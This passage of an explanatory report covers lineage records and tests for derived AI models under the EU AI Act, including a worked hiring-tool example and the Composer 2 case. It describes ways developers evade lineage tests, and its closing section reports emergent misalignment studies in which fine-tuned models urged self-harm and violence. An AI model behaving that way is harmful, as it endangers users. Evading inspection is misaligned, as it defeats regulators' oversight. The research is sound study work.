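| Parent | Open-weight 70-billion-parameter model, release 2.1, hash 5d73…e18b, downloaded 4 October 2027 | Annex IV item 2(a); the model that the one-third test compares with |
| Earlier ancestry | Trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, according to the developer's documentation; copy saved | Base compute of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP; systemic-risk class |
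| Maker | The company, on rented chips, not acting for the original developer | Whether it is a downstream modifier; provider of the system |
| Data | Dataset HIRE-3, hash 88c0…4d1f: about 200,000 applications received by retail employers in 2024 to 2026, labelled with their hiring decisions; 100 million tokens, three passes; contains personal data; duplicates removed | Annex IV item 2(d); California's AB 2013 |
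| Method | Full fine-tuning to predict the hiring decision; all parameters changed; four runs with different random seeds, of which one missed the accuracy target; run 3 chosen on validation data | Evidence behind the test results |
| Compute | Run 3: 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP from tokens and parameters, 1.37 × 10²⁰ from chip-hours; the other three runs: 3.8 × 10²⁰ | One-third test; Annex IV item 2(c); California's and New York's totals |
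| Order | Trained 11 to 14 October; quantised to 8 bits 20 October; tested 25 October | Shows that the tests used the released weights |
| Evaluations | 5,000 held-out applications, test set hash 61b9…c3aa: agrees with a panel of recruiters in 84 per cent of cases (base model 71); shortlists 30 per cent of men and 29 per cent of women | Annex IV item 2(g); baseline for substantial modification and for Colorado's material updates |
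| Purpose | Ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs; not for promotion | High-risk class; changes of intended purpose |
| Planned changes | Quarterly retraining; the gap between men and women may widen by at most one point from version 1.0 | Predetermined change, Annex IV item 2(f) |
| Decision on the model | The company is not the provider of a new general-purpose model: its run used 0.002 per cent of the base compute, against a threshold of 33 per cent | One-third test |
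| Decision on the system | New high-risk system with the company as provider; conformity assessment completed 3 December 2027 | Articles 16 and 43 |
| Responsible people | Prepared by the lead engineer, approved by the head of compliance, both named, with dates | ISO/IEC 42001 clause 7.5.2; accountability inside the company |

The two decisions need separate lines because their answers differ. A single line reading "not new" would be badly wrong about the system, although it would be right about the model.

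The compute entry gives a figure from each of the Commission's two estimation methods as an easy check, and the two figures differ by only about 9 per cent. Even if the three discarded runs were counted, the company's compute would still be thousands of times below the one-third threshold. Listing those runs lets an assessor see how many attempts it took to produce the released version.

The same compute line shows that the American frontier laws don't apply, even if the base model's computation counts. The decision on the model relies on the developer's figure of 15 trillion tokens, so the company saved a copy of the source page. If the developer later corrects the figure, anyone can redo the division.

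In April 2028 the company retrains the model on another 20 million tokens, in three passes. It leaves LR-001 unchanged and writes LR-002, with version 1.0 as the parent. The new run used 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which brings the company's running total to 1.5 × 10²⁰. Version 1.1 shortlists 30.2 per cent of men and 28.8 per cent of women, so the gap has widened from 1 to 1.4 percentage points, which is within the planned limit. The company records the decision on the system as "planned change, no new conformity assessment" and attaches the two test reports.

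### Common mistakes

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to record the parent model's name without its version. If the publisher later replaces the files and a customer then reports that the tool mistreats older applicants, the company may look for the fault in the wrong base model and mistakenly clear or blame itself.

Overwriting the old record does more damage. If the company updates LR-001 to describe version 1.1, it loses the entry that matches the logs from January to April, along with the baseline for measuring drift. A rejected applicant who complains about a February decision would receive an explanation based on a model that did not exist at the time. Each version needs its own entry, and corrections to an old entry should be dated additions that leave the original readable. Version control software does this automatically, and clause 7.5.3 gives version control as an example of controlling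 changes to documents.

Another error is to hash the wrong file. Engineers often hash the model when training ends and then quantise it for delivery. The recorded hash then won't match the file customers receive, and an investigator can't tell an innocent conversion from an undisclosed change.

"Retrained" is also ambiguous. If the April run continued from version 1.0, that version is the parent and the computation accumulates from quarter to quarter. If the run started again from the base model with old and new applications together, the base model is the parent, version 1.1 is a sibling of 1.0, and there is a good argument for comparing each run with the threshold separately. Both totals are tiny for the ranking tool, but a company that trains on hundreds of billions of tokens a month could become a model provider in the first case and not in the second.

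Blank fields are ambiguous. An empty "earlier ancestry" line could mean that the parent has no ancestors, that the company doesn't know, or that someone forgot. SPDX lets the writer distinguish "none" from "no assertion", and a company using another format should make the same distinction. If the base model's compute is unknown, the company should record that and describe what it did to find out, since it may need that evidence to use the EU's fixed fallback threshold.

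Software can easily catch copied values. In the sample code in C2PA's guidance, a model's structure file, parameter file and training dataset all have the same hash and document number, presumably as placeholders. In a real record, identical hashes for three different files would mean that somebody had pasted a line and not finished editing it, and a few lines of code could reject the record before anyone signed it.

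## Checking whether a lineage record is complete and true

A lineage record can be free of copying errors and still be false. An inspector who receives the applicant-ranking company's record can quickly confirm that the hashes match the files, the dates are in order and no field is blank. These checks don't prove that the company started from the model it names, or that it used no other. To find that out, the inspector has to compare the record with what other people have published about the same models, or test the company's model.

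### How complete the public records are

Most public lineage records are on Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) covered every public repository created there up to 2 September 2026 and found a description page, or model card, for 66.4 per cent of 3.03 million models. The study checked only that the file existed, so a one-line card counted.

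A little over a year earlier, Laufer and colleagues had found cards for 67 per cent of 1.86 million models. The AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models began between the two counts, but the share did not rise. The duties probably apply to very few of these models, so this is not evidence of mass lawbreaking. Still, the law has not visibly changed what ordinary developers write down. The larger improvement came earlier, since a 2024 study of 32,111 cards, summarised by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that fewer than half of the models had one.

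Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from tags that uploaders add themselves. According to *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), a July 2025 snapshot of the site contains about 3.02 million such links. The snapshot doesn't show how many links are missing, because a model whose uploader left out the tag looks exactly like one trained from scratch. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a declared relative almost always have a model card, and that missing cards are far more common among models with no declared relatives. Undeclared derivatives are therefore likely to be among the least documented models.

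A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". An automatic card may record lineage better than a handwritten one, because the training software can copy in the name of the model it loaded.

Licences are a useful cross-check on a lineage record. In 320,065 parent-child pairs, Laufer and colleagues found a different licence on the child in 15 per cent, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the licence agreement, but it was most often replaced by the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such term. Some of these changes may be lawful, but they give an inspector a reason to ask whether the developer read the parent's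 documentation.

In their survey of people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who build on them, Ajibode and colleagues also asked why lineage is hard to trace. Respondents could choose several obstacles:

| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Publishers (%) | Users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across websites and papers | 54 | 42 |
| Creators did not document the base model | 40 | 45 |
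| Several overlapping adaptations, hard to separate | 36 | 24 |
| Later models not clearly linked to earlier ones | 36 | 22 |
| No standard format | 34 | 27 |
| Inconsistent model names | 26 | 23 |

Only 22 per cent of the publishers said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models. The most common reason for gaps was lack of time, which 64 per cent said was always or often a problem. About 10 per cent said the same of secrecy about the base model. A gap in an open model's record is therefore most likely due to lack of time. This finding does not carry over to closed commercial models, because a company that wants to hide its base model is unlikely to publish on Hugging Face.

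To verify a base model, 60 per cent of publishers and 40 per cent of users relied on tags and cards, while only 24 per cent of publishers and 15 per cent of users inspected the weights or carried out a manual audit. A mistake in one card can therefore pass into the records of every later model in the lineage. If an inspector finds the same parent named in five places, four of those records may simply repeat the first.

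Public cards contain even less legal reasoning. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards for variants of the AI Act's name and number, and two of them classified the matches by hand. They found 1,394 genuine mentions, including 1,012 on model cards, or about one model card in 2,000. Most were a sentence or paragraph claiming compliance or passing responsibility to the user. Only nine cards argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of the nine treated 10²³ FLOP as the Act's own definition of a general-purpose model, although the figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A card can describe lineage well without mentioning the Act, and the search excluded cards not in English. Even so, an inspector can rarely expect to find a public explanation of why a modifier thinks it is not a provider.

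### Comparing the weights

The most direct way to test a claimed parent is to compare its weights with the child's. The inspector needs the weight files for both models, and the models must have layers of the same shape.

If the company used LoRA, the test is close to conclusive. Subtracting the parent's matrix from the child's leaves only the adapter:

W′ − W = sBA

With an adapter of width 16, the difference has a rank of at most 16, so 16 independent patterns are enough to reconstruct all of its 4,096 rows. If the company had started from an unrelated model, this would normally take 4,096 patterns. Quantisation adds small rounding errors, but 16 patterns would still account for nearly all of the difference.

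Full fine-tuning leaves no such exact trace, but it usually changes each weight only a little, so the child's weights remain strongly correlated with the parent's. Two independently trained models have almost uncorrelated weights, even if their architectures are identical, because each started from different random weights.

An inspector can also detect merging from a model's weights. Suppose one weight is 0.20 in the first candidate parent, 0.40 in the second and 0.26 in the merged model. A mixture of 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second would explain this. If the same proportions fit millions of other weights, the inspector has identified both parents and how they were mixed. If the record names only one parent, the merged weights will not fully match it, which shows that the record is incomplete but not what is missing. Merging methods that treat each layer or weight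 differently are harder to reverse.

Correlation between two models' weights doesn't show which model was derived from the other. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same base will resemble each other and the base, so one company could name the other's model as the parent and pass a crude check. A developer can also try to hide a parent by reordering the units inside each layer. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes a position-by-position comparison of the weights unreliable, so the inspector has to match up the units first.

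Researchers have tried to automate the comparison. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods against their own. Neural Phylogeny uses only the weights. On language models derived from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, it recognised about 80 per cent of true descendants but wrongly matched 33 per cent of unrelated models for Llama and 21 per cent for Qwen. Neural Lineage compares both the weights and the features a model extracts from data. Among image classifiers, it found 94 to 100 per cent of true descendants, with 2 to 13 per cent false matches, but it needed too much storage to run on language models. Both results come from researchers who were proposing a competing method, and who had to adapt Neural Lineage because they assumed an inspector would not have the fine-tuning data.

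Neural Lineage did worse when Shang and colleagues presented an earlier ancestor as the direct parent. It accepted 87 per cent of true parents and 10 per cent of false ones on one family of image classifiers, and 80 per cent of true parents and 18 per cent of false ones on another.

### Comparing the outputs

An inspector who cannot get the weights can still test the model by sending it prompts. In the simplest test, the inspector sends the same prompts many times to the two models being compared, because a language model samples its answers and may give a different one each time. The inspector measures how much the two sets of answers differ, then pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random, and measures the difference for each split. If the original difference is larger than in 99 per cent of the random splits, the models are probably not the same. The inspector chooses the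 false-alarm rate in advance, here 1 per cent.

Testing whether a model's answers have changed suits a bank that wants to know whether its vendor has replaced "version 4" without notice. The test does not establish ancestry, because a fine-tuned model is supposed to answer differently from its parent. To establish ancestry, an inspector has to show that the two models are more alike than unrelated models would be.

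Shared unusual mistakes are good evidence that one model descends from another. Suppose the inspector finds 200 questions on which the claimed parent gives an odd wrong answer, and unrelated models give the same wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. An unrelated model would repeat about ten of these mistakes on average, and the probability of it repeating 25 or more is below one in 10,000. This calculation depends on the 5 per cent rate, which is hard to estimate because developers train their models on much of the same web text, so models with no common ancestor can share mistakes. The inspector therefore has to measure the rate on models whose independence is well established.

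Extensive fine-tuning weakens the test. Shang and colleagues tested two methods, IPGuard and KRM, that compare how image classifiers label borderline pictures. After several rounds of fine-tuning on new tasks, these methods recognised only 13 to 22 per cent of true descendants and wrongly matched 10 to 18 per cent of unrelated models, which is little better than guessing. The figures may not apply to language models, whose open-ended answers contain much more information than a label does, but the underlying problem remains because the test relies on behaviour that fine-tuning may have replaced.

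Output tests can reveal distillation that weight comparisons miss, because a distilled student can have entirely new weights and still repeat its teacher's odd answers. But the inspector can't tell from the answers whether the student's developer distilled the teacher, fine-tuned it or trained on web pages containing its text. A merged model may resemble each of its parents slightly without clearly matching any of them.

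### Attesting the fine-tuning trajectory

Shang and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their idea is that what the child kept from the parent, together with what it lost or altered during fine-tuning, should add up to what the parent had. For a language model the procedure has five steps:

1. The inspector obtains the weights of the child (θ_C), of the claimed parent (θ_P), and of the starting point from which somebody trained the parent (θ_0).
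2. The inspector calculates a fourth set of weights, θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C. This is a working model of the same shape, which stands for the change that fine-tuning made.
3. The child, the parent and this "evolution model" each answer 300 prompts, on subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics, five times.
4. The parent model converts all the answers into vectors, and a small network combines the child's vector with the evolution model's. The researchers trained this network beforehand on pairs of models whose relationship they knew.
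5. The inspector measures how closely the combined vector points in the same direction as the parent's. The score is near 1 for a close match and near 0 for none.

In one family of image classifiers, direct parents scored about 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57, great-grandparents 0.39 to 0.45, and unrelated models below 0.2. Shang and colleagues therefore treat a score above 0.3 as evidence of common descent and one above 0.7 as evidence of a direct parent.

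On language models, the method recognised 97 per cent of true descendants in the Llama family and 99 per cent in the Qwen family, with false match rates of 2 and 1 per cent. The results were about as good on 20 further models from four other families. Shang and colleagues also tested false claims that present a close relative as the direct parent. For the Llama models, they report an area under the curve (the probability that a true parent scores higher than a false one) of 0.977.

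These are by far the best figures, but they are less reassuring for an inspector for three reasons. The test on false claims used sibling models in place of real grandparents, because the researchers had too few suitable language models. The two main families had only 27 and 51 derived models. The researchers also selected these models using Hugging Face's descriptions, so the known relationships came partly from the same kind of self-declared record that the test is meant to check.

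The starting point θ_0 is a more practical problem. When the claimed parent is a base model, θ_0 is the set of random weights from which its developer began training, and developers rarely publish those. Shang and colleagues did not have them for Llama 3.1, so they used Llama 3.1 itself as the starting point, treated models fine-tuned from it as the parents, and tested whether further fine-tunes came from those parents. The error rates therefore apply to models two fine-tuning steps away from the base model. The applicant-ranking company fine-tuned its base model directly, so an inspector would need the original developer's help to run this test, or would have to compare weights instead.

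The method held up against mild tampering. On image classifiers, removing 10 per cent of the weights before fine-tuning barely affected it. Heavier pruning made language models much harder to trace, but also much worse at their tasks. A developer who knows the prompts can train the model to answer them as an unrelated model would, and this weakened the test most on language models. The researchers suggest using fresh prompts, so an authority should keep its prompts secret.

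Distillation is the more serious weakness. The student may have a different architecture, and then nothing can be subtracted. Shang and colleagues get round this by distilling the student back into a model with the parent's architecture and testing that instead. They tried it on image classifiers, with a parent that was 89.9 per cent accurate:

| Accuracy of the student (%) | Students correctly traced to the parent (%) |
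|---|---|
| 65.4 | 76 |
| 50.3 | 54 |
| 48.6 | 36 |

The first test misses one student in four, so the paper overstates the result when it describes it as almost perfect detection. The paper argues that a thief wants a good student, and that good students are easier to trace. The trend in the table supports this, but even the best student was far less accurate than its parent, and the experiments did not include distilled language models.

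Their Qwen collection included merged models, but they counted these together with the other derivatives, so the error rate for merging alone is unknown.

| Test | What the inspector needs | True descendants recognised | Unrelated models wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only (Neural Phylogeny) | Both models' weights | 79 to 80% (language models) | 21 to 33% |
| Weights and features (Neural Lineage) | Both models' weights, and data | 94 to 100% (image classifiers) | 2 to 13% |
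| Output fingerprints (IPGuard, KRM) | Borderline examples from the parent, and answers from the suspect | 13 to 22% (image classifiers) | 10 to 18% |
| Trajectory (Shang and colleagues) | Weights of the child, the parent and the parent's starting point | 97 to 99% (language models) | 1 to 3% |

With a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, comparing one suspect model with 500 possible parents would produce about ten false matches. A lineage test is therefore much better at confirming or refuting a named parent than at finding an unknown one.

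### What no test recovers

No test of the finished model recovers the amount of computation used to develop it. The distance between its weights and its parent's is a poor measure, because merging two models can change every weight with almost no training, and a long run in small steps may end close to where it began. Runs that the developer discarded leave no trace in the released weights.

An inspector also can't recover the training data from the weights. If the inspector already has a particular document, they can test whether the model predicts it unusually well, which is some evidence that the developer trained on it. But they can't identify training documents that nobody thought to test, or count the training tokens, so they can't use the weights to check the figure of 100 million tokens in the ranking company's record.

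For these entries the inspector has to use evidence from outside the model, and bills for rented chips are probably the most useful. The ranking company recorded one released run and three discarded ones, which together used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the chip speed in the Commission's example, that would take about 285 chip-hours. An invoice for roughly that amount supports the record, while one for 5,000 chip-hours would need explaining. The inspector can't rule out that the company also bought time elsewhere or owns chips. But a modification above the one-third threshold would have needed about 1.2 million chip-hours, which is hard to hide in a company's accounts.

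An inspector can also repeat a small fine-tuning run. The released version took only about 71 chip-hours, so an authority could fine-tune the recorded parent on the recorded data and compare the result with the company's model. The two files would almost certainly have different hashes, because tiny differences in how chips order their arithmetic accumulate during training, but the models should still make similar decisions. If the repeated model shortlists women and men at nearly equal rates and the company's model does not, the record probably omits some of the data or a training step.

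### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor's coding model Composer 2 is the best-documented recent case of a missing parent, and most of it can be checked against the companies' own statements. After the launch on 19 March 2026, an outside developer known as Fynn spotted the parent from an identifier in Cursor's network traffic. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reproduces the identifier, which ends in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". This includes the name of the parent, Kimi K2.5, and "rl", the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning.

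The accounts differ slightly on who found the connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that employees of Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, examined the model themselves. Both accounts may be true, but the identifier is the evidence others could check.

Both companies confirmed the connection. In a statement on 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2 and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss". Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, later published on Cursor's website, names the base model.

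Cursor is the only source for the share of computation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute "spent on the final model", according to his post of 20 March as reproduced by Dataconomy. The Decoder paraphrased this as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which would be a different quantity, so an inspector should work from the original wording. Moonshot's statement mentions Cursor's "high-compute RL training" but gives no figure.

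By Robinson's figure, Cursor is well above the one-third threshold and would be the provider of the modified model in the EU. That would change only if Cursor had overstated the ratio of its own compute to the base model's by a factor of about nine.

Cursor named the parent of the next version, *Composer 2.5*, from the start. The May 2026 launch post identifies the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85 per cent of the model's compute to additional training, which would be nearly six times the base's compute. The page's chart divides the rest between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, which suggests that Kimi K2.5 was itself built on Kimi K2. A record that named only Kimi K2.5 would omit Kimi K2.

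Nobody outside Cursor could have settled the question by comparing weights, because Kimi K2.5's weights are public but Composer's are not. An authority with access to Composer's weights could make the comparison. If K2.5 does continue from K2, whose weights Moonshot has also published, the authority could also use K2 as the starting point for a trajectory test. These checks would confirm the parent, but the authority would still need Cursor's training logs and Moonshot's compute figure for the base model to check Cursor's share of the compute.

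### Finding a derivative that nobody has declared

Every test described so far requires a suspected base model to start from. Fynn found one by accident, which is unlikely to happen again. VentureBeat reports his observation that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and that Cursor quickly closed the gap in Composer 2. The interception would also have revealed nothing if the company had renamed the model on its servers.

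The parent model's developer is the most likely informant, because it knows its model best and may lose money. Shang and colleagues describe such a case, in which an owner becomes suspicious after comparing outputs and then seeks the weights through legal channels. But an owner who permits modification has little reason to complain, and Moonshot, for example, congratulated Cursor.

User reports are also a weak source. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that 41 of more than a million discussions on Hugging Face mention the AI Act, and 15 of those 41 reported alleged violations. One person opened ten of the 15, and other users reported that person as spam in three cases. Of the other five, four concerned licences and copyright, one concerned ethics, and none was about a hidden parent model.

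An authority could itself check models with published weights for undeclared parents. Suppose it screens 10,000 models for descent from one popular base, and 100 of them are undeclared descendants. With the error rates that Shang and colleagues measured on Llama, the test would find 97 of them and wrongly flag 198 other models. Two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, so the authority could use the results only to decide which developers to question. The search would also miss closed models like Composer, where undeclared parents probably matter more. The AI Office can request documents and evaluate a closed model, but it first needs a reason to pick that one. Whistleblowers may provide a reason, but otherwise discovery depends largely on luck.

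### A public model registry

A registry would give regulators an entry for each model on the market, listing its fingerprint, its maker and its parent's fingerprint. An authority that found an unregistered model would not have to prove anything about its parent or compute, because the missing entry would itself be the breach. If a base model turned out to have a flaw, its developer could look up the models descended from it and warn their makers, which no one can do reliably today.

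The entries could also be tested. Confirming a named parent is easier than searching for an unknown one, and the tests do it fairly well. A hosting site such as Hugging Face could do part of this checking at upload, since it usually holds the files of both models and could compare their weights automatically. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend automated checks and templates on the site for compliance with the AI Act, and a check on the declared parent would fit easily into the same system.

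Some developers seem to want better lineage records. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, users put a requirement to disclose parent models and training dependencies among the three measures they thought would help most. Publishers preferred standard names, enforced version numbers and a visual graph of each model's ancestry. A registry would make all of these easier to provide. China already has a limited registry in its published lists of generative AI services that the authorities have accepted.

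The main objection to a registry is that it would mostly catch careless companies. A company that wanted to hide its base model could register a false parent or claim to have trained from scratch, and outsiders would have difficulty disproving this without the weights. But a false entry would give an authority a specific violation to punish later, whereas saying nothing about the base model at launch, as Cursor did, may break no rule.

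The number of models is another difficulty. Between the two counts, Hugging Face grew by nearly 1.2 million models, or very roughly 2,700 a day, and many of them are experiments that hardly anyone will use. Requiring all of them to be registered would burden hobbyists, who already say they lack the time to write documentation, and would fill the list with entries nobody checks. A duty limited to models that companies sell or build into products would be far smaller. It would cover both Composer and the applicant-ranking tool, but not a student who publishes a fine-tune as a hobby.

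Companies also have commercial reasons for keeping a parent secret. The choice of base model may reveal a product's costs, or embarrass a company that presents itself as a research laboratory. A registry could keep the parent's name confidential and publish only a hash of the name combined with a long, secret random number. Without the random number, anyone could hash the names of the few dozen popular base models and see which one matched. In a dispute, the company would reveal the name and the number to the authority, which could recalculate the hash and confirm that the name was the one originally registered.

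## Judging from the record whether a model has become a new one

Even if the inspector finds every entry in the applicant-ranking company's record complete and true, the inspector still has to decide whether the company has made a new model or a new system. Most of the legal tests depend on how a change affects the model's behaviour, whereas a lineage record describes what the company did to the model. The record therefore helps only if facts such as the training method or the number of tokens predict a change in behaviour.

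### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues' study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect the record of a modification to judging whether it produced a new model. They suggest either testing the original and modified models and comparing the results, or using facts about the modification to predict what such tests would show.

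For the direct comparison they prefer capability profiles, which Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, use to decide whether a model is general-purpose in the first place. A profile gives the model a level in each of four areas, which Sun and colleagues list as attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The level reflects how demanding the tasks can get before the model starts to fail. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences in each area:

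d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

where C is the original model's level and C′ the modified model's. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has levels of 4.0, 4.5, 3.5 and 3.0, and the company's version has 3.8, 4.4, 3.5 and 2.5. The distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.8.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this measure, the L1 distance, over the largest single difference (here 0.5) because successive changes add up. If a retraining lowers the reasoning level by another 0.3, the distance from the original becomes 1.1. A regulator could therefore track a model through several companies; the one-third test works badly for this. The distances add up only while each level keeps moving in the same direction. If the retraining instead raised reasoning back to 3.0, the final model would be only 0.3 from the original, although the two steps measure 0.8 and 0.5. That seems right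 for a test of behaviour, because the model has mostly returned to where it started.

A profile misses a change if the modified model gets different questions right but the same number of them. To catch this, the study turns to Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, which compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. For questions with m options,

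c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, but both are right on only 70. On the 10 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option 6 times. Counting only final answers, c_obs is 0.76 and c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653, so κ is about 0.31. The two models have the same accuracy but give different answers to 24 of the questions.

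Choosing a cut-off for CAPA is awkward because, when the calculation uses probabilities, an unchanged model may not score 1 against itself. If a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to the correct option and 10 per cent to each of three wrong options on every question, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.52 and the score is 0. An inspector would first have to compare the base model with itself to find the score that indicates no change.

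Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by their range of abilities, and because CAPA scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Profiles have a serious gap for a hiring tool, though, because fine-tuning could teach the model to mark down applicants with career breaks without changing its reasoning or comprehension. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities don't, and leave measuring tendencies to later work.

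*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to measure models' tendencies. It treats a tendency as something a model can have too much or too little of. Each task has a range of levels that lead to success, so a reckless model and a timid one can both fail the same choice between gambles. The researchers tested four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, in six families of models. Levels estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together gave better predictions than either alone. The researchers did not test bias against groups of applicants, so a regulator would still need a scale for that.

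### Predicting the change from the record

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider predictors that take less work than testing: the cost of the modification, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, and its "strength", such as the number of parameters changed. A good lineage record contains most of these. Not every predictor suits every method, and for quantisation they regard only strength, such as the number of bits per weight, as applicable.

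Whether a change adds or removes skills or knowledge also matters, because adding them is much harder, according to the study. The same amount of compute may be too little to teach a model chemistry but more than enough to remove its safety training.

The study proposes an experiment to find out which predictors work. A regulator would pick a common method, such as quantisation, and vary it systematically, for instance at 8, 6 and 4 bits. It would apply each setting to several models and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. If the settings predict the changes well, the regulator could convert a threshold for behaviour into a threshold for bits, tokens or compute.

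The study sets no threshold of either kind. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the number as a policy choice, and say they had no data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible threshold. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict the maximum change that a given amount of fine-tuning could cause in a model. If they are right, the company can't rely on a token cap for its quarterly retraining and has to test the model after every run.

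No later work appears to have run this experiment as proposed. The closest is *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied pruning, quantisation and distillation. It measured how much probability a model gives to correct reference answers in mathematics, coding and question answering, rather than capability profiles. The damage from the same settings varied about a hundredfold across twelve public models, and no single ability was always the worst affected.

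Some of their results support the idea of proxies. In one family of small models, quantisation with one scale per output channel did much damage at 3 bits but little at 4 bits or more, a pattern a regulator could turn into a rule. For pruning, adding the model's size, amount of training data and original performance cut the prediction error for mathematics by about 40 per cent, but adding the same three facts made predictions for question answering worse.

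Cheng and colleagues' distillation experiments are a more direct warning about compute. They trained small models on a teacher's answers with a fixed budget of about 200,000 tokens. Models trained on the same text about twelve times over got worse at question answering. In the largest of them, the average probability of the correct next token fell to less than a hundredth of what it had been. With nine times as much distinct text and the same budget, the models improved. The same compute had opposite effects, which is a good reason for the record to list the number of passes separately.

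Cheng and colleagues also found that doubling the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, increased the damage to mathematics and coding ability about tenfold. The applicant-ranking company's record omits the learning rate and should at least link to the file of training settings.

Evidence on ordinary fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, of two small models trained to use software tools, one kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy on general knowledge tests and the other only 61 per cent. The size of the change to the weights is not a reliable guide either. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026), an ordinary adapter trained on school mathematics kept 44 per cent of the base model's accuracy on harder problems, while a specially compressed adapter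 kept 97 per cent. Comparison with an ordinary adapter of matching size showed that size alone did not explain the gap.

More training does not always change a model more. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models for five passes over harmless data such as science questions. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two passes, then less common. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended roughly as safe as they began, so for those models a record of five passes should have worried an inspector less than a record of one.

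### Small fine-tunes with wide effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave almost none. The fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

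The run used very little compute. If each example had about 500 tokens, the whole dataset had 3 million tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example, the one-third threshold is 5 trillion tokens, about 1.7 million times as many. A fraction low enough to cover a run of that size would also cover nearly every hobbyist.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that emergent misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. A record reading "6,000 coding examples, one pass, full details of compute attached" could therefore describe the harmful model or a harmless one. An inspector would have to read the examples to tell which, and in the educational case the difference lay in why the user wanted the code.

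Later experiments show how much the effect depends on the base model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, using the same LoRA recipe each time. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a model that always misbehaves after fine-tuning. A model that misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards would score 0.5.

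| Base model | Average score over thirteen datasets |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Model size did not explain the ranking. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost competence, because fine-tuning also lowered its results on ordinary tests by almost seven percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided the effect because its unusual architecture meant that the adapter reached the attention weights of only 16 of 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so another random seed could change some of the figures. Still, the table suggests that an inspector may learn more from the parent's name than from the compute, provided somebody has already tested that parent.

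For twelve of the thirteen datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls scored close to zero. The records of a harmful run and its control would be almost identical except for the description of the answers.

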